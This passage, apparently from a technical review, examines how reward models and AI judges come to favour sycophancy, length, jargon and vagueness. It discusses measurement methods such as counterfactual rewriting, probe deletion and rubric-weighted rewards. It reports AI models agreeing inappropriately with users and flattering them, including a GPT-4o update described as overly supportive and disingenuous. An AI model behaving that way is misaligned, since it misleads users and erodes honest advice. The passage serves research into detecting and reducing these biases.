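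This is good evidence that changing the preference labels alone wouldn't have made these three models much less sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about human raters, since GPT-4o supplied Tülu's preference labels. Raters' tastes could also influence a model before preference training if some of the example answers came from models already trained on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning. They argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

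Information about the user can also make a model more agreeable after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user directly before a message designed to elicit agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

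### Automated judges that reward support

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria. This removes the influence of raters' wish to be agreed with, but the rubric can still favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected would lead judges to favour sycophantic answers when emphasised. For each value, they used one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite.

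Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from prompts that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and under the social harmony rubric the judge had to favour answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, and the judge scored them. Training then used each answer's standing within its group:

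advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in score large effects. If the answers to a prompt are equally good apart from how much they agree with the user, even a slight preference for agreement will determine which ones training reinforces.

After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the suppressed rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The average difference between the emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 percentage points, up from 0.34 after ten steps. By the end, models trained with the emphasised rubric agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

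The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. The test messages contained no valid claims, so the experiment can't show whether the suppressed rubrics made models challenge users who were right. A rubric can also discourage flattery explicitly. The one in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) penalises answers that change with the user's stated opinion.

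### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the withdrawal as a response to public concern about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model overly supportive and disingenuous, and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

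In a longer account that May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

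The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test specifically for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

Flattery is harder to detect in a thumbs-up than in most preference labels. The person pressing the button is usually asking about their own belief or plan, and they normally see only one answer, so they can't compare it with a franker one. They may also press it long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from rewarding thumbs-ups. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one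 with the thumbs-up reward and one without, and testing both on users who are wrong.

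## Testing reward models with rewritten answers

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can change one feature of an answer and see whether its score changes. Much of the evidence so far comes instead from unedited model answers, in which features tend to occur together. For example, friendly answers in a dataset may score higher than hostile ones because the reward model favours friendliness, or because the hostile ones contain more typing errors. Comparing average scores can't distinguish between these explanations, however many answers the dataset holds.

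*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature's effect as the average change in the reward model's score if the feature changed and everything else in the answer stayed the same. Measuring this requires counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. To get thousands of pairs, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answers.

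### Rewriting an answer twice

The rewriting model may also change things it was told to leave alone. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors. Reber and colleagues show the damage this does by testing a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening.

| Version of the review | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
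|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The typing errors in the original answer lower its score by two points. GPT-4o removed them along with the opening vowel in the first rewrite, so comparing the original with that rewrite wrongly suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the errors, so comparing the two rewrites gives the vowel's true effect, which is zero.

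This double rewriting is the RATE procedure. If answer y to prompt x has the feature, its estimated effect is

r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y))

and if y lacks the feature, the effect is

r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y)))

Here r is the reward model's score, and "add" and "remove" are GPT-4o's rewrites. Averaging over all the answers gives the overall effect. As Reber and colleagues put errors into more of the words in the vowel reviews, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

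Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel if unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first condition fails if, for example, GPT-4o makes more unintended changes when removing a feature than when adding it. Researchers can check for this by grading the rewrites. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), AI judges gave rewrites a score from 1 to 10 for how well they added or removed one feature and preserved the rest.

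Length is especially hard to isolate because a model has to add content to lengthen an answer, and that content disappears when the model shortens the answer again. The procedure can't cancel out this change in content because it always accompanies the change in length. The result therefore also reflects whatever GPT-4o adds, whether useful facts or padding.

With that caution, the effect of length looks much smaller under this procedure than in the correlations. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that raw averages greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of positive sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how researchers have measured it. The developers of one reward model had tried to remove the bias, but the model had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started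 to penalise complexity instead.

The growth in answer length after RLHF can still be real. If the features a reward model scores highly usually appear in longer answers, a policy trained on its scores may still write longer answers. A developer who penalised length would then be addressing a side effect of how the reward model scores those features.

### Five features, five hundred questions

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it.

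The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. To test sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. To test vagueness, they used questions about language technology research, which need specific answers.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features, but three of the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required expertise. Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama language models, scored the same pairs. Three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged them directly.

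Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is how often a judge prefers the version of an answer with more of a feature, such as jargon. Miscalibration is how often the reward model's preference differs from that of the human majority.

| Pair | Score, plain version | Score, jargon version | Reward model prefers | Most people prefer | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
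| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Jargon | Jargon | No |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Plain | Plain | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Plain | Jargon | Yes |

The reward model prefers jargon in three of the five pairs, so its skew is 60%, while people's skew is 40%. It disagrees with people on three pairs, so miscalibration is also 60%, three times the 20-point gap between the skews. A reward model could match people's skew exactly and still disagree with them on most pairs, if it preferred jargon in different pairs than they did.

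Both measures ignore the size of the score gap. A reward model that always gives jargon an extra 0.01 points has a skew of 100%, though the preference would hardly affect a policy trained with a strong penalty for drifting from its starting model. RATE's average effect is more informative about training, while skew is more informative about best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking of the answers.

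### Where reward models and people agree

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Substantial |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

People favored structured answers about as much as the reward models did, and mostly on the same questions. Unless those readers were wrong about what helped them, the reward models match their preferences here and a developer has little to correct.

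The reward models failed most clearly on jargon. People rejected it in four pairs out of five, while the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time, a rate that doesn't reveal the problem by itself. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed on about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). On these questions, the reward models seem to have been unable to predict when technical language would put readers off.

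The reward models did better on sycophancy than the general-purpose judges, which chose the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such a judge could therefore get more flattery than the raters would have rewarded.

The human majority votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when all three people chose the same version and 2/3 when two did, so random choices would average 0.75. After the researchers removed ties, participants averaged 0.72 on length and 0.74 on sycophancy. People did lean towards shorter answers overall, but three other participants might well have chosen differently on any given pair. No reward model can reliably match votes like these, so some of the measured miscalibration is noise. Agreement was higher on structure (0.81) and vagueness (0.86), although the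 judges for vagueness were researchers who knew what the study was about.

The rewrites also sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In the researchers' example for length, the short answer is that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol, so it differs in content and jargon too. A person who rejected it may have disliked the jargon rather than the length.

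### What the two correlations compare

In the paper's best-known result, having more of a feature in the rewritten pairs had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs matter more, because they show that on average people slightly favoured answers with less of a feature, while the reward model favoured answers with more.

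The average of −0.12 also understates people's preferences, which were evidently strong but mostly cancel out because they run in opposite directions for different features. When one version has a feature, the other lacks it, and the order is evenly shuffled, the correlation equals twice the skew minus one. By this formula, people's correlation would be about −0.58 for jargon, −0.33 for length and close to +0.8 for structure. The paper's own values may differ because it measures some features by degree, such as length in tokens.

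The researchers calculated a separate correlation for the reward models' training data, using 2,500 examples. The labels favoured structure and jargon. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation in the training labels was close to people's correlation on the rewritten pairs. So the labels don't seem to have favoured length or vagueness any more than the test participants did, and the reward models can't simply have learned their preference for these features from an overall tendency in the labels.

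People supplied few of these training labels, although the paper calls them human preferences. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the dataset's 81,973 pairs.

| Who or what judged the answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

People made fewer of the choices than even the last row suggests. For 6,709 of those pairs, Liu and colleagues picked the winner by applying a rule to existing safety labels. Under that rule, refusals win on harmful prompts and lose on harmless ones. Only 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the dataset, are based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were. The reward models in the experiment used a later version of the dataset without about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs, which barely changes these proportions.

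The slight advantage for jargon in the labels may therefore reflect how ArmoRM scores answers. The comparison between people and reward models on the rewritten pairs still holds, since people judged most of those pairs. But it doesn't show that training exaggerated a weakness in human raters, because human raters contributed so little to the labels.

However, a reward model's preferences can differ from those of the model that labelled its data. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model penalised confidence and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. These results are hard to reconcile with the 89.5% preference for structure, and suggest that such findings depend heavily on how researchers write the test pairs.

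### What the base model contributes

Developers build reward models from language models that already have biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases in ten leading reward models. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as the answer.

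Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. The original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

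They then trained reward models on both families using identical data and settings, so the labels couldn't explain any difference between them. The gap narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in these experiments. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had trained on about 632,000 other pairs before the Skywork data. Christian and colleagues still found a large gap there, though the method used to train those models may have helped preserve it.

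This is strong evidence that the same labels can produce reward models with different values. It doesn't show that a preference for jargon or vagueness has the same origin, because the answers were single words and the features were moral themes. A developer who chose Llama for its speed or licence would also have chosen between "love" and "freedom" without asking any rater, which is a problem even though neither answer is a mistake.

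Reward models may similarly inherit stylistic preferences from their base models. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model may favour its own base model's phrasing, which would give extra reward to a policy built on the same base. An inherited preference could also explain why Wu's reward models favoured longer answers even with half their labels reversed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs could help show how much of the preference for jargon reward models inherit from their base models. They report averages over Gemma and Llama reward models, but a researcher could train both families on the same data and compare their skews. If the base models already assigned higher probability to the jargon versions, and the reward models' skews varied with those probabilities, the base model would be a likely source. If the skew appeared only after preference training, the labels or the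 training method would be more likely sources.

### Regression before and after training

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared a reward model before and after it had trained on HH-RLHF. Both versions came from the open-source project OpenAssistant, and the earlier one had already trained on other preference data. The researchers mostly analysed existing answers. GPT-4 Turbo marked each one for 19 features, of which two were "targets" that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the score:

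score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + … + β₁₉ × feature₁₉ + error

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two answers to a prompt have in common. A coefficient β of 2 means that answers with the feature score two points higher than answers without it, if they match on the other 18. (The researchers would drop any feature that overlapped too heavily with the rest.)

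Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The two versions don't score on exactly the same scale, but the results don't support the idea that these raters' labels made the reward model favour polished prose. Much of its preference for eloquence predated training on those labels.

The regression covers many features at once and needs no rewriting, but like Movva and colleagues' analysis, it can't control for features that nobody has listed. Rewriting avoids that problem but requires trusting the rewriter. It would make sense to find suspect features with regression or automatic feature discovery, then test them by rewriting answers.

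Revel and colleagues tried a small version of the second step. They had another language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%. Because they rewrote each text only once, this result could include the kind of side effect that RATE cancels.

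When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the disagreement isn't always an error by the model. The reward model preferred the answer that human labelers had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's marks supported the human label only 34% of the time when both versions of the reward model contradicted it, compared with 86% when both agreed with it. Some of the contradicted labels may be wrong, although a reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a mistake.

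### Teaching a reward model that the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to repair reward models, through a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a feature such as jargon, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and left the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, in some cases including ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

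Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The averages combine clear successes with changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
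| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. The reward models chose the longer version less often, but they were hardly better at choosing it when people did. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

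The researchers attribute the results for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the reward models' skews had started at or below people's. That seems right for structure, because people wanted the lists. For sycophancy, it depends on whether people's choices are the right standard. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, so a reward model that learned to choose it less often would look worse by this measure even if its choices were better.

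Overcorrection is a natural result of the design. The feature appears only in the losing answer of every new pair, so the reward model can learn that jargon is bad, rather than that jargon doesn't make up for a worse answer. It might then give a lower score to an answer that uses the correct terms when a doctor asks about a drug interaction. Adding the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would make it useless for predicting the label, so the reward model would be less likely to learn to reward or punish it.

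The new pairs also have the flaw that double rewriting was meant to fix. GPT-4o rewrote the loser but not the winner, so the reward model could learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's editing. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in the test and any such penalty would roughly cancel. The training and test rewrites also used the same instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the repair would work on jargon from another source. *DynaCF* (2026) instead keeps the loser fixed and rewrites the winner to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone. If the winner then scores below the loser, its surface features had decided the comparison.

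## Removing unwanted features from the reward model

The repair Bharadwaj and colleagues tried can train a reward model to penalize jargon instead of ignoring it. Developers can make a reward model ignore a feature by deleting it from the model's internal representation of an answer, replacing the single score with a sum of scores on named criteria, or adding training comparisons in which the feature makes no difference. Unlike the length corrections, these methods can in principle handle features that a program can't count.

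### Deleting a direction

A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer turns h into the score. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to a feature, then deleted it. For length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite each one at two to three times its original length. They averaged h over the long solutions, subtracted its average over the short ones, and scaled the difference to a standard size. The result, p, is a linear probe, and the correction is

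h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far an answer lies along the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it. This method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights v, the correction subtracts α(p·h)(p·v) from the score. Suppose α is 1 and p·v is 0.4, and that p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer loses 1.2 points and the short one loses 0.4, so the long answer falls by 0.8 relative to the short one. If p·v is −0.4 instead, the reward model was penalising length, and the same correction raises the long answer by 0.8 relative to the short one. The developer therefore doesn't need to know whether the reward model favours or penalises length before applying the correction.

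The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. The last column comes from a separate probe and shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the correct answer contained a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure".

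| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Accuracy lost to a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

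DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and did well on long correct solutions only because they were long. The correction removed this bias but could not give the model the ability to do mathematics. The four newer models had the opposite bias, marking correct solutions down for being long, after their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length. The probe closed much of the gap for three of them, but the change for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant.

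The results for hedging are better. The average penalty fell to about zero, and the reward models' remaining preferences depended more on whether they could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time in both cases. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34% when it couldn't. On mathematics, the difference was smaller (60% and 51%).

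Removing the whole direction can also make a reward model worse. In the test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B. But it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, presumably because that model's direction also contained useful information. Removing half of Skywork-Llama's direction left its correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to choose α for each model.

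Reward models also favoured options in certain positions, such as the first or last in a list. DeBERTa's accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics varied with the position of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. The probe reduced this to 4.3 points, but barely changed Skywork-Llama's standard deviation, which went from 7.6 to 7.7 points.

When Fein and colleagues combined the corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their statistical test rules out a loss of five points or more. This is a loose standard, because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

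Removing length improved best-of-N selection only slightly. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The probe did better than the curve subtraction of Huang and colleagues, which lowered the average to 61.2%. Their curve removes the correlation with length across pooled prompts but not within each prompt.

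A probe for length in mathematics may also have a different effect outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, AllenAI-Llama already gave longer answers higher scores, and using the mathematics probe increased the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing an earlier overcorrection, but it could equally be a new bias towards long answers. None of these tests shows whether removing one bias strengthens another. Lamparth and colleagues later investigated that question.

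### Agreement and writing style

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred an answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement reduced this in most cases, but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen 8B preferred the user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. When the model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

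Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases, while sycophancy is complex. As evidence, they trained classifiers on the reward models' internal activations. The classifiers separated long from short solutions with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, but deserved from undeserved agreement with only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the second task is more demanding because it requires knowing whether the user is right, whereas a classifier can recognise a long answer without knowing whether the length is useful. A classifier for unnecessary length might also perform poorly.

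A reward model may also favour the writing style of particular language models. To measure this, the researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. An answer counts as typical of model m when this difference is high:

typicality = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same figure under the other nine)

Subtracting the median matters because any fluent answer is fairly probable under all ten models. The correlation between typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1, ignoring sign, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models didn't consistently favour text typical of their own base models. The correlation was 0.19 for Skywork-Llama and its Llama base model, but −0.05 for the smallest Skywork-Qwen and its base.

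Fein and colleagues argue that deleting a single direction can't fix this, because style is entangled with content and its effect on the score varies with the prompt. Deleting whatever makes text typical of Qwen might also delete what makes Qwen's answers good. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for sycophancy. The researchers give no before-and-after scores for style. When they removed one direction, their classifiers' AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, no worse than the 0.51 to 0.77 for length. The correlations may also partly reflect quality, since nobody rewrote the same answer in different models' styles.

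### Adding up named criteria

Instead of a black-box reward model, Gaebler and colleagues used a reward built from a rubric. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

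r(x, y) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₈₉g₈₉

Each g is the answer's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers estimated the weights from preference labels, but an AI model supplied the labels. For each prompt, the model they planned to train read the constitution and picked the best of several answers, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. The fit uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings:

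P(y comes next) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r) over the answers not yet ranked)

If three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the first has a 51% chance of ranking first. The second then has a 62% chance of beating the third, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 32%. Fitting searches for the 89 weights that make the roughly 800 actual rankings most probable.

Sycophancy needs special treatment because a model may praise a poem regardless of the user's opinion. The grader removes that opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and measures how much closer the original answer is to the user's view. If the model gives a poem four out of five when the user says they love it but three when the user gives no opinion, the extra point counts as sycophancy.

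The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3. It was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. All three models were given the same constitution, so Gemma's positive weight must reflect how Gemma applied it. Gaebler and colleagues don't establish why Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy. Gemma may have been unable to recognise it, because the researchers had generated convincing feedback for every rating from one to five, and Gemma ranked these answers without seeing what the model would have written had the user kept quiet. The criteria also overlap, so the sycophancy weight may partly reflect a preference for something else, such as encouragement.

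In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hard to find. With a rubric, a developer can read the weight and change it. The researchers used this penalty:

r′ = r − k · s · (movement towards the user's view + movement away from it)

Here s is the standard deviation of the original rewards, so when k is 1, each point of movement lowers the reward by one standard deviation. The penalty applies to movement in both directions because a model could otherwise learn to contradict users for show.

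For each prompt, the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. They then measured how much the model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties reduced this effect in all three models, eventually to below the level in the commercial and open models used for comparison. The improvement extended to written arguments, though training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the effect remained even when minimising sycophancy took priority over everything else, partly because the grader made mistakes.

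A more general safeguard is a sign constraint, which prevents behaviours marked undesirable in the rubric from getting a positive weight and desirable ones from getting a negative weight. For Gemma, the constraint would usually set the sycophancy weight to zero, which stops rewarding sycophancy but doesn't discourage it. A developer who wants to discourage it still needs the penalty.

Fixed signs would be a poor idea for a feature like courtesy, which improves some answers and worsens others. The rubric avoids this problem by building context into its criteria. For example, it treats excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate faults. This makes the reward easier to interpret, but leaves the grader with the difficult judgement of what is excessive.

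The penalties had little effect on knowledge, measured with 200 MMLU questions. On an instruction-following test, Gemma generally scored above its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Gemma alone required about 2.35 million grades. Because the models were only trained to imitate answers from fixed sets, the experiments don't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning would learn to produce answers that the grader scores too highly.

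### A bias the rubric cannot express

Leaving information out of a rubric can also protect against biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues described a person and asked which of two jobs suited them better. Women held at least 90% of positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. To bias the labels, they reversed each label that went against the gender stereotype with probability q. The share of labels matching the stereotype rose from 52–58% at q = 0 to 100% at q = 1.

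They trained five ordinary reward models on the corrupted labels, used each to select training answers, and tested the resulting policies. As q rose, the policies recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also recommended more stereotypical films, although the training had covered only jobs. Policies trained with the rubric changed little on either task.

The rubric has a criterion for treating otherwise identical people differently, but none that records which gender benefits. Suppose one answer recommends the mostly female job to Ashley and another recommends the mostly male job. If both answers get the same scores on all 89 criteria, they get the same reward whatever the weights, so no number of biased labels can teach the reward model to prefer the first. The result was similar with and without sign constraints, which supports the explanation that it came from the missing information.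 The reward model could still learn a bias through a criterion that correlates with the stereotype.

The comparison was somewhat unequal. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job comparisons, all open to corruption. The rubric's weights came from 200 of these comparisons and about 600 clean rankings from other tasks, which would have kept the weights stable. A fairer test would train the ordinary models on the clean rankings too. Leaving information out also prevents the reward from learning any good reason that the rubric doesn't express.

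### Moving answers to the wrong question

Rubrics and probes both require someone to name the unwanted feature or the criteria that should count. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *RRM*. They observed that an answer's relevance depends on the question, while its length and bold text do not. Moving two answers to a question that neither addresses therefore removes their relevance but keeps their length and formatting.

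Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, added comparisons in which a relevant quality changes. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the qualities that matter for a question, then to improve or worsen an answer in one of them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious features and Crome as strengthening the influence of relevant ones, though Crome also uses ties. The table gives invented examples of both methods.

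| Source of the comparison | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | How do I treat a minor burn? | "Cool it under running water for 20 minutes, then cover it." | "Run it under water." | First wins |
| RRM | How do I treat a minor burn? | "Run it under water." | A long guide to baking bread, with headings | First wins |
| RRM | How do I treat a minor burn? | The bread guide | One line about tyre pressure | Tie |
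| Crome | How do I treat a minor burn? | "Run it under cool water for 20 minutes. Don't use ice or butter." | "Run it under water." | First wins |
| Crome | What is the capital of Peru? | The same improved burn answer | "Run it under water." | Tie |

Crome's improved answer is longer, so training on the fourth comparison alone might make the reward model favor longer answers. The fifth comparison puts the same two texts in a context where the advice is useless and labels them a tie, so the extra length gets no credit.

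For a tie, training minimises

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. The expression is smallest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal. A reward model that adds 0.62 points to the longer answer gets 0.740, so training reduces the bonus.

This may not remove the bonus everywhere. A reward model could learn to treat off-topic answers as ties and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones, because the original labels still reward length there. Liu and colleagues prove that their labels rule out an effect of features that don't depend on the prompt, but their proof doesn't cover a preference for length that applies only to relevant answers, since relevance depends on the prompt.

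### Results of RRM and Crome

Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 comparisons and could make 14 more from each. They took a random half of the new comparisons and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. This gave 2.4 million training examples in total. Srivastava and colleagues used a different dataset and retrained RRM on it for comparison. All the reward models below are versions of Gemma-2-9B, and the figures are their accuracy on RewardBench.

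| Study and reward model | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ordinary | 80.6% | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
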